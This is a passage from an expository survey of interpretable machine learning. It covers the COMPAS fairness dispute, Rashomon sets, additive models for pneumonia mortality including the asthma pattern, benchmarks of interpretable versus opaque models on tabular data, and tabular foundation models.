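In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. By Rudin's account, its journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after controlling for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that any such surrogate may rely on different features from the model it approximates. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the data, so a linear model may depend on race because it can't fit the nonlinear effects of those two features.

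A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a score is 0 for people with no prior offences or one, and 4 for people with two. Group A consists of people with no offences and people with two, while everyone in group B has one. The linear model

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{offences} - 2 \times [\text{in group B}]$$

reproduces every score exactly. It appears to show that belonging to group B lowers a person's score by two points, yet the actual formula ignores groups. Even perfect fidelity would not have shown whether COMPAS used race.

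This objection does not answer all of ProPublica's criticism. The journalists also found that COMPAS more often wrongly flagged black defendants than white defendants as likely to be rearrested, and more often failed to flag white defendants who were rearrested. Anyone can calculate these error rates from the scores and outcomes without knowing the formula. Angelino and colleagues found the same pattern in COMPAS and in their own rule lists, although none of the lists used race, even when it was available as a feature.

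The readable rules suggest an explanation. Black defendants in the data had an average of 4.4 crimes on their records, compared with 2.6 for white defendants, and tended to be younger. A model that predicts rearrest for young people and people with long records will therefore flag Black defendants more often. Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate a list's fairness more easily when they can see its rules, not that their own lists are fair.

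### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In her 2018 essay, Rudin gives two main arguments against a necessary trade-off between performance and interpretability. She argues that when the columns of a dataset have natural meanings and the data has been prepared carefully, logistic regression or a rule list usually performs about as well as neural networks and forests. She also argues that published comparisons exaggerate the gaps, because researchers tune their own methods more thoroughly than the ones they compare them with, and journals tend to reject papers that report small gains. Researchers who develop interpretable models have the same incentive to report large gains.

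She also argues that a comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out most of what analysts do. They fit a model, look at the results, correct the data or invent better features, and fit again. In her New York manhole project, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data, while corrections made after reading the models led to significant improvements. The team's most accurate models were sparse and used features developed during this process.

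This is a strong argument for using a readable model during development, but a weaker one for keeping it as the final model, since a team could use a regression to help clean the data and then train a forest on the result. Rudin recommends opaque models as a benchmark for what accuracy is possible. The final choice depends on whether the forest is still more accurate once the data are clean, and in New York it was not.

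Credit scoring provides more evidence. In 2018, FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize for submitting an additive model instead, and she reports that interpretable models were as accurate as the others. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at FICO when it was called Fair, Isaac, had described a similar result in a reply to Breiman's 2001 paper. An additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin wrote in 2025 that it is the norm. Settling the disagreement would require comparisons across many datasets.

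Rudin therefore proposes, as policy, that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

She also qualifies the thesis, accepting that some high-stakes task may require a complete black box, although she has not encountered such a task. Interpretable models can take a lot of computing and expert time to build, and many organizations have nobody trained to do it. She acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is harder to define. By 2025 she had narrowed the claim to tabular data with noisy outcomes, which excludes image recognition and language, where large networks dominate. Her "simple" models also include additive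 models and optimized trees. She agrees that plain linear models and CART trees often lose accuracy. For example, the risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot represent.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models starts from an observation of Breiman's. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, measured how large the effect is. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a margin $\theta$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training error $\hat L(f)$ is within $\theta$ of the lowest in the class:

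$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest training error. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

For example, take the ten rules of the form "predict rearrest for anyone with more than $k$ prior offences", with $k$ from 0 to 9. Suppose the rule for $k=3$ misclassifies 34% of the training cases, $k=4$ misclassifies 35%, $k=2$ misclassifies 36%, and the others misclassify 37% or more. With a margin of two percentage points, the Rashomon set contains three of the ten rules, so the ratio is 30%.

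Semenova and colleagues argue that if a large share of a complex class of models is accurate, some of its simple members probably are too. Suppose 1% of the models in a large class are accurate and 500 of its models are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the chance that none of them was accurate would be about $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the data, Semenova and colleagues calculate that 526 simple models out of 100,000 are enough for a 99% guarantee. If only 0.1% of the class is accurate, the number needed rises to 5,156.

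The paper acknowledges that real simple models are not a random sample. Its more realistic argument assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar errors. For example, a tree's steps can closely follow a smooth curve if the tree has enough leaves. Under these assumptions, simple models occur throughout the Rashomon set, and a larger set contains more of them. But the assumptions can also imply that an accurate simple model exists whatever the size of the set, because a simple model close enough to the best complex model will have similar errors.

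Without such neighbours, even an enormous set may contain no simple model. Under the parity rule, the outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten answers are yes. A tree can ask the ten questions in any order, which alone gives more than 3.6 million different perfect trees, but each has at least 1,024 leaves.

Experiments can show whether real data are more like the random sample or more like parity. Semenova and colleagues compared five algorithms, from logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small trees), on 38 datasets. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven levels deep. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms' accuracies were within about five points of each other, and all five did nearly as well on test data as on training data. The algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios.

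This evidence is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. First, a "large" ratio in these experiments was around $10^{-37}$ percent, far below the 1% in the worked example, so the result concerns differences between minute fractions. Second, the margin for counting models as equally good was five percentage points. In Breiman's experiments, the forest beat the single tree by 3 points on the breast cancer data and by about 1 on the diabetes data, so this margin would count them as equally good on both.

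The paper provides a quick test to run before the slower search for a simple model. An analyst can try several standard algorithms, and if they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is worth trying.

### How noise enlarges the set

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a reason why the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that are nearly as good as the best, should be large for data about people. Whether someone is rearrested depends partly on events that no record contains, such as whether they find a job. This noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so models that look good in training do worse on held-out data. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees, where the ratio is larger.

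A short calculation shows why noise makes models harder to tell apart. If each label flips with probability $\rho$, a model with error $e$ has a new error of

$$e' = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)e$$

Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 15%. If a fifth of the labels flip, their errors become 26% and 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so a Rashomon set with a four-point margin now includes the weaker model. The variance of the better model's error on a single case, $e(1-e)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

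Semenova and colleagues tested the steps of this account separately. As they added noise to four datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) selected shallower CART trees. In 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees, from one level to seven. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees with at most four levels rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments like these and that the theory behind it is incomplete.

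In the calculation above, noise made both models worse, and the weaker one entered the set because its disadvantage became harder to detect. A high Rashomon ratio can even indicate that no model in the class is useful. If half of all defendants are rearrested, a class containing only "always predict yes" and "always predict no" has a ratio of 100%, even though both models are useless.

This affects how much the Broward result can prove. The rule lists and COMPAS were each wrong about one person in three, and Angelino and colleagues concede that justice-system data do not yet support highly accurate predictions. Some of that error may be chance, and the rest may come from facts missing from the records. If so, better data could make the outcome less noisy and give a flexible model more patterns to find. COMPAS collects far more information than the three rules use, with no visible gain in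 accuracy, but its questionnaire may ask the wrong questions.

### Choosing among equally good models

Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS with only age and prior offences. It returned the same list all ten times. The list predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. But for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, this list predicts no rearrest, while the list at the start of this section predicts rearrest. A court would have no good reason to prefer either list based on their accuracy.

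Rudin considers this freedom an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find most sensible, or add requirements, without losing accuracy. She notes that some other interpretability researchers disagree. They worry that if a small change in the data produces a different list, the reasons on the list may reflect the sample more than they reflect crime.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a neural network describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and another training run could produce an equally good network that works differently. Readable models share part of this problem. The three rules show exactly how the list reached its prediction, but they don't show that an accurate model has to treat young men differently. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which extends Rashomon sets across several kinds of model,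 found that a feature's importance can vary substantially from one kind to another. An analyst who examines only rule lists, or only forests, may therefore mistake a property of that kind of model for a fact about the data.

One response is to let people choose from the whole set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys algorithms that do this for small trees and rule sets, including one that lists trees from best to worst so that the user can stop after seeing enough. Computing the full set still takes enormous memory and time, even for sparse trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced an approximate method that regularly recovers almost all of the set with orders of magnitude less memory and time. A court could then search the set for an accurate tree that ignores sex, or count how many equally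 accurate trees would change the prediction for a particular defendant.

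## Predicting death from pneumonia with an additive model

On the rearrest data, choosing a readable model over an opaque one sacrificed little accuracy. Researchers in Pittsburgh faced a harder choice in the mid-1990s, when their most accurate model for predicting deaths from pneumonia was a neural network. They wanted to help doctors decide which patients could safely recover at home, where treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

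Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients from 78 American hospitals and tested them on another 4,352. Each record had 46 features, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died, so a model could reach 89% accuracy by predicting that everyone would survive. The researchers therefore measured how many patients had died among those each model ranked as safest. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% or so had died. All eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. To show reliably that another model differed from logistic regression, the researchers would have needed between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients.

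The neural network's lead over logistic regression on these records was therefore small, at about 0.02 of AUC according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). That paper also cites a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, on a second dataset. Those figures match *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the outcome included severe complications and emergency intensive care as well as death. But the same kind of regression scored 0.829 with half as much training data, and the 2005 paper suggests that the regression's method of selecting variables may have caused the drop to 0.77 with more data. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863.

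### The asthma rule

The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) gave 30 times as much weight to deaths among patients labelled low-risk as to survivors labelled high-risk. The rules labelled 1,521 test patients low-risk, of whom 15, or 1%, died. Their accuracy was only 45%, because they labelled thousands of survivors high-risk. With equal weights, accuracy rose to 90%, but almost 10% of the patients labelled low-risk died.

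Caruana and colleagues report that the rule learner learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

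The records show what happened to patients under the care they received, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know what would happen without that care. Suppose that 6% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records learns the 6% and recommends home treatment. Testing it on other patients from the same hospitals can't reveal the mistake, because those patients also went to intensive care and 6% is the correct risk for them. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either.

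In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not check this because everyone in their data was an inpatient, and a trial that sent patients home at random would have been unethical. The 2005 study included outpatients but still needed a similar assumption. Its network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, while doctors treated 280 at home, and each group had five dire outcomes. From this, Cooper and colleagues estimated possible savings of about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done just as well at home.

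If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural network almost certainly had too. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known to look for it. They therefore chose logistic regression over the neural network. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could see and set to zero or make positive.

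### Curves and pairs of features

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 1997 records with a generalized additive model. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The first sum has one curve for each feature, and the second adds a term for each pair of features in a selected set $S$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. The algorithm fits the curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few. The pneumonia model kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features.

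A reader can view each pairwise term as a heat map. The heat map for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but is highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer. For two yes-or-no features, the term is a table of four numbers, which is enough to represent exclusive-or, a relationship that no sum of single-feature curves can express.

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model of this type, in *InterpretML*. An EBM builds its curves from many small decision trees, each using only one feature. Training starts with the same prediction for every patient. The algorithm measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes, fits a small tree to those errors using age alone, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. For instance, if the tree's output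 for patients over 70 is 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01 raises that part of the curve by 0.005. The algorithm then recalculates the errors and does the same for the next feature, cycling through all the features thousands of times.

The trees that use only age add up to a single step-shaped curve. A random forest also combines many trees, but each one mixes several features, so they don't reduce to a set of curves. For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The variation between resamples gave error bars for each curve.

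### One patient's risk

The pneumonia model's baseline score is about −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age curve adds 0.35 for a patient of 86, and a fever above 41.5°C adds a full point or more. If the fever adds exactly 1 and every other term is zero, the patient's score is

$$-2.197 + 0.35 + 1.00 = -0.847$$

and the risk is $1/(1+e^{0.847})$, or 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age curve contributes −0.27 and the risk is 19%.

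Suppose the older patient also has asthma, and the model scores asthma at −0.30 (an invented value). The risk falls from 30% to 24%. If a doctor changes that score to +0.30, the risk becomes 37%. This doesn't require retraining the model or changing any other curve. The doctor can also delete the asthma term without biasing the model's predictions, because the algorithm shifts every curve to average zero over the training patients.

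### Accuracy of the additive models

Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset from a modern hospital, where the task was to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
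| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairwise terms had an AUC 0.014 higher than logistic regression. Given 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it would rank about 14 more of them correctly. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on five random splits of the same records. An EBM without pairwise terms averaged 0.853, boosted trees 0.848, a random forest 0.845 and logistic regression 0.837, with standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.008. The lead over logistic regression looks real, but the lead over boosted trees may be due to chance. Neither comparison included a neural network. If the 1990s network was about 0.02 better than logistic regression, it was roughly level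 with the additive model.

Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from the shapes of the curves. For the regression, medical experts had divided continuous features into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The ten pairwise interaction terms raised the AUC by only 0.003, so interactions seem to matter little for this outcome.

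The readmission model is harder to read because it has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to work through. Caruana and colleagues therefore sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's score. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from 40 inpatient visits in total, 19 of them in the past year. The model is what Lipton calls decomposable, since each term can be understood separately, but it is too large to be simulatable.

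### Finding the asthma term and correcting it

The 2015 model learned the asthma pattern again, and the pattern is visible in the model's graph for asthma. Caruana and colleagues proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the original project had missed. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing anything.

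The graphs revealed all three patterns, but a graph does not show whether a pattern is a mistake. A reader who did not know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Some patterns puzzle experts too. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues thought retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump. The second might reflect how doctors treat patients over 85 or be an artefact of the model.

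A doctor who recognizes that the asthma pattern is misleading still needs outside knowledge to correct the term, because the records contain no asthmatic patients treated at home. The correction would probably lower the model's AUC on the test data, where asthmatic patients did survive more often, so a team that chose between the two versions by test score alone would probably keep the dangerous, uncorrected one.

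### Interactions among three or more features

A model with pairs still can't represent an effect that depends on two other features at once. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows this on 1,000 artificial cases in which one feature's curve takes four different shapes, depending on whether each of two other features is positive or negative. An EBM with curves alone explained 48% of the variance in the outcome, and adding pairs raised this to 71%. The paper's model, CALM (conditionally additive local model), explained 99%.

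CALM gives a feature several curves and uses simple conditions to choose between them. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the first adds 246 rentals to the prediction and the second subtracts 122. The algorithm finds such conditions by training an opaque model of boosted trees and looking for features whose effect in that model varies from case to case. For each of these features, it grows a small tree that separates the cases where the effect differs. It keeps only the trees that help to reproduce the opaque model's predictions, then fits the curves to the real outcomes. The method uses ideas from model simplification to build a model that is interpretable by design, but it can't find an interaction that the opaque model didn't learn.

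CALM's results on 24 real datasets were more modest than on the artificial test, which suited it. It was more accurate than a curves-only EBM on 11 datasets and matched it on the other 13. Compared with an EBM that included pairs, CALM was more accurate on one dataset, equally accurate on 12 and less accurate on 11. Where boosted trees beat the curves-only model, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. Full two-feature surfaces usually improved accuracy more than CALM's conditional curves did, even though CALM could represent some interactions among three features.

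CALM's main advantage is that each feature has a single plot, whereas the bicycle model with pairs spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps. But in CALM the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, so moving from 6 am to 7 am changes the prediction by more than the hour's curve shows. Dotted lines on the plots mark these hidden jumps, and a feature with many interactions can have a lot of them.

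### Different curves with the same accuracy

When features are correlated, an additive model can divide their effect between them in many ways. Suppose every patient who wheezes has chronic lung disease and vice versa, and together the two raise the score by 0.6. The model could give 0.3 to each, or 0.6 to one and nothing to the other. It could also give 1.0 to lung disease and −0.4 to wheezing, which would make wheezing look protective. All three versions make identical predictions. Real features rarely overlap perfectly, but when they nearly do, many divisions fit the data almost equally well. Deleting a column and retraining is also riskier than editing a curve, because correlated features can take over the deleted feature's effect.

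The training procedure therefore affects which features appear to matter. An EBM that visits every feature in turn tends to spread an effect across related features, while one that always picks the most useful feature next tends to concentrate it. Chang and colleagues trained both versions on the Broward County rearrest data, with AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745. The first showed a clear effect of race and the second almost none. A reader of the second model might conclude that race played no part, even though the model could be capturing its effect through correlated features.

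Software settings can make a similar difference. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, since February 2024 the default training smooths the curves, which may change their shapes, and no longer simply takes the features in turn. In *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, Charran (2023) reports the related problem that EBMs can pick up spurious pairwise interactions with redundant features.

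Even a single feature's curve depends on the algorithm used to fit it. On intensive-care records, Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's predicted risk dipped near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, so the dips probably reflect more aggressive care, much as the asthma pattern did. A model built from smooth curves, called splines, didn't show the dips. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the EBM's curve still dropped at 175 and jumped at 225, so the dips alone don't prove the medical explanation.

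Chang and colleagues ran a broader test of this kind on the pneumonia records. They kept the patients' features, generated artificial outcomes from five known sets of curves, and measured how closely each algorithm recovered the curves. For each set, they scored the algorithms from 0 for the least faithful to 100 for the most faithful, then took each algorithm's lowest score. An algorithm that favours flat curves with occasional jumps scored 64, the EBM 40 and the spline model 4. On the real outcomes, the AUCs of these three models had differed by only 0.001.

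## Benchmarks on tabular data

Breiman treated an additive scorecard that beat a neural network as an exception, while Rudin considers such results the norm. The pneumonia records cover only one disease, so they can't settle the disagreement. Comparisons across many tabular datasets can show how often an interpretable model is as accurate as opaque ones, and how much accuracy it loses when it isn't.

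### Additive models and opaque models

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports a comparison across nearly 100 classification datasets on subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of them, a model simple enough to follow could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy, but on the rest the simpler model was less accurate.

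Additive models are more flexible than a handful of rules. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on a total of 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently more accurate. Networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and more features, though this advantage narrowed over time. The link with dataset size fits the theory of estimation error.

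The results of such a review depend on how each of its 143 papers tuned its models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, instead ran a single experiment that compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on the same twenty datasets. They tuned the models in 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

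*GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study by five of the six researchers, had reached the same conclusion two years earlier. It tested five additive models and six others on twelve datasets, mostly with default settings. Its results for individual datasets show differences that such a conclusion can hide. The table compares the EBM, the best additive model overall, with a linear model and with XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The last five rows show prediction error, where lower is better.

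| Prediction | Rows | Measure | Linear or logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the water safe to drink? | 3,276 | F1 | 0.464 | 0.631 | 0.642 |
| Will the patient have a stroke? | 5,110 | F1 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.930 |
| Will the telecom customer leave? | 7,043 | F1 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.782 |
| Will the borrower repay? | 10,459 | F1 | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.710 |
| Is income above $50,000? | 32,561 | F1 | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
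| Will the bank customer subscribe? | 45,211 | F1 | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.899 |
| Is the airline passenger satisfied? | 103,904 | F1 | 0.875 | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Price of a car | 205 | error | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Student's final grade | 649 | error | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.800 |
| Violent crimes | 1,994 | error | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.343 |
| Bicycles rented per hour | 17,379 | error | 0.499 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
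| Value of a house | 20,640 | error | 0.352 | 0.181 | 0.163 |

XGBoost did better on seven datasets and the EBM on five, but many of these gaps are no larger than the variation between test folds. XGBoost's lead was more than twice that variation only on the airline satisfaction, bicycle rental and house value datasets, which all have more than 17,000 rows. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two models performed almost equally well on the income and bank datasets, which are also large.

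Zschech and colleagues described the gaps as marginal. When they compared the best interpretable model with the best opaque one on each dataset, the largest difference in error was 0.019, for bicycle rentals. That difference is small in absolute terms, but it made XGBoost's error, at 0.041, about a third lower than the EBM's.

Zschech and colleagues' comparison also favoured the interpretable models. They counted seven models as interpretable and four as opaque, then compared the best test score in each group, so the larger group had more chances of a high score by luck. On the airline data, the best of the seven was ExNN, with an F1 of 0.951. Each ExNN curve can depend on a mixture of all the features, and Zschech and colleagues found its plots hardly interpretable when many features are involved. XGBoost's lead was 0.012 over ExNN and 0.018 over the EBM.

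Whether these results disprove a "strict" trade-off depends on the definition. If it means that opaque models win on every task, one counterexample disproves it, and the table has several. Crook and colleagues' definition requires a conflict only on some real tasks, so ties on other datasets can't refute it. The bicycle data don't prove it either, because someone might still find a readable model that matches XGBoost. Kruschel and colleagues are right to reject the universal claim, but a bank needs to know how much accuracy it would lose on its own data, and that loss ranges from nothing to a substantial amount.

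### Interpretable models compared with one another

Kruschel and colleagues also found that among recent additive models, the EBM and IGANN, which learns its curves with neural networks, offered some of the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability. Both appear in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a much larger benchmark of 216 real datasets. It tests nine interpretable methods on 137 regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, and seven methods, including four of those nine, on 79 classification tasks with two possible answers. The benchmark shows how much results depend on which interpretable model an analyst picks, but it can't measure the gap between interpretable and opaque models because it includes no opaque ones.

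In regression, the choice of model mattered a great deal. The EBM ranked first, followed by IGANN, by a linear model with added products and powers of the features, and by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. For the bank, that formula might be "debt ratio times the square root of late payments". Nearest neighbours, single trees and plain linear models came last. The EBM beat symbolic regression more often than not, but the difference was usually not significant. Anyone with a calculator can work through a short formula, while an EBM's curves may have hundreds of steps. In these tests, symbolic regression was therefore one of the most accurate kinds of model as well as one of the most readable.

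The differences between datasets mostly follow the theory. Nearest neighbours did worst when there were few examples per feature. The lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to exactly zero, ranked higher in these conditions. Linear models did badly where the relationship between the features and the outcome was far from linear. Where it was nearly linear, trees and nearest neighbours ranked low, since a tree can approximate a slope only with a series of steps. When one feature closely tracked the outcome, the choice of method made little difference.

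Unexpectedly, symbolic regression did very well on small datasets, but its relative performance fell as the number of rows grew. More search time didn't help. Its formulas stayed short even with more data, probably because the selection rule penalized length too heavily for them to capture finer patterns. Relaxing the penalty might produce a more accurate formula that fewer people could read.

In classification, the EBM had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, was clearly the worst. The other five methods performed similarly, and the properties of a dataset did little to predict which would do best. The only clear pattern was that logistic regression improved relative to decision trees when a single feature separated the two classes well.

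A plausible reason for the overlap is that a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of a cutoff. If one model gives a borrower a 10% risk of default and another gives 25%, the loan is approved either way when the cutoff is above 25%. But cutoffs can't be the whole reason, because the overlap persisted when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. Noise in the outcomes may also contribute, since it makes models harder to tell apart.

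The benchmark also measured how much extra computing time simpler models need. The search for optimal trees was slow, but it produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method with almost the same accuracy. IGANN, which produces smooth curves, was the slowest of the timed methods. The lasso, however, trained quickly, used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression and was no less accurate. Sparsity therefore doesn't by itself make training slow, and a long search for the best tree matters little to a bank that retrains its model once a year.

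### Tabular foundation models

A new kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model, has overtaken both additive models and boosted trees on small datasets. It is a neural network that has already trained on a great many tables before the bank uses it. The bank gives it the whole table of past borrowers and their outcomes, together with the new applicant, and the network outputs a probability of default without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, the same process by which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

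Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* traces tabular foundation models to TabPFN, which handled small classification tasks in 2022. A second version in 2025 accepted about 10,000 rows and 500 features. TabICL, released the same year, scaled to about 500,000 rows.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard that tests tabular foundation models against strong competition. It tried each tunable method with its default settings and 200 random alternatives, and also averaged the best versions of each method into an ensemble. With this much tuning, the best ordinary neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees. On small datasets, the foundation models performed best even without tuning.

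TabArena ranks models with Elo ratings, as chess does. A rating depends only on how often a model beats the others, and a lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In June 2026, TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1642 on the 36 smaller datasets, and the best tuned boosted trees, from a program called LightGBM, had 1389, according to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. The 253-point difference implies that TabPFN-3 would beat LightGBM on about 81% of datasets. It doesn't show by how much, because narrow wins count the same as large ones.

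Accuracy is a more useful measure of the size of the margin. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares a newer version of TabICL with interpretable and opaque models on four collections of classification datasets. The models include CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, and TICL³, the paper's own method.

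| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

Across all 386 evaluations, the EBM was on average 1.1 points less accurate than CatBoost and 3.5 points less accurate than the foundation model TabICLv2. The accuracy a user gives up by choosing the EBM has therefore roughly tripled because a more accurate alternative is now available. Logistic regression was 8.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

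These tests suited foundation models, because Eisenberg and colleagues trained on at most 1,600 rows of each dataset. With 100,000 rows, an EBM might trail by less, or by more if the outcome depends on interactions it can't express. The pattern was similar on 119 regression datasets, where the error, as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation, was 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for the EBM.

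By October 2026 several companies had foundation models of about the same quality. AIMultiple's *tabular models* tested 13 models on 19 datasets and found no significant difference among the top five. On 15 of the 18 datasets with a single winner, the winner's lead was smaller than the variation in its own score across test folds. The differences on the other three were real. For example, LimiX-2 predicted diabetes with an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.844 for the runner-up.

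### Naming the features of a neural network

If opaque models are now more accurate on many small tables, one response is to keep the opaque model's features and make only the last step readable. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) introduces a method that first trains an ordinary neural network on the task. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then re-expresses the first network's last hidden layer as a set of features. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, and only some are active for any given row. A linear model adds up the active features to make the prediction.

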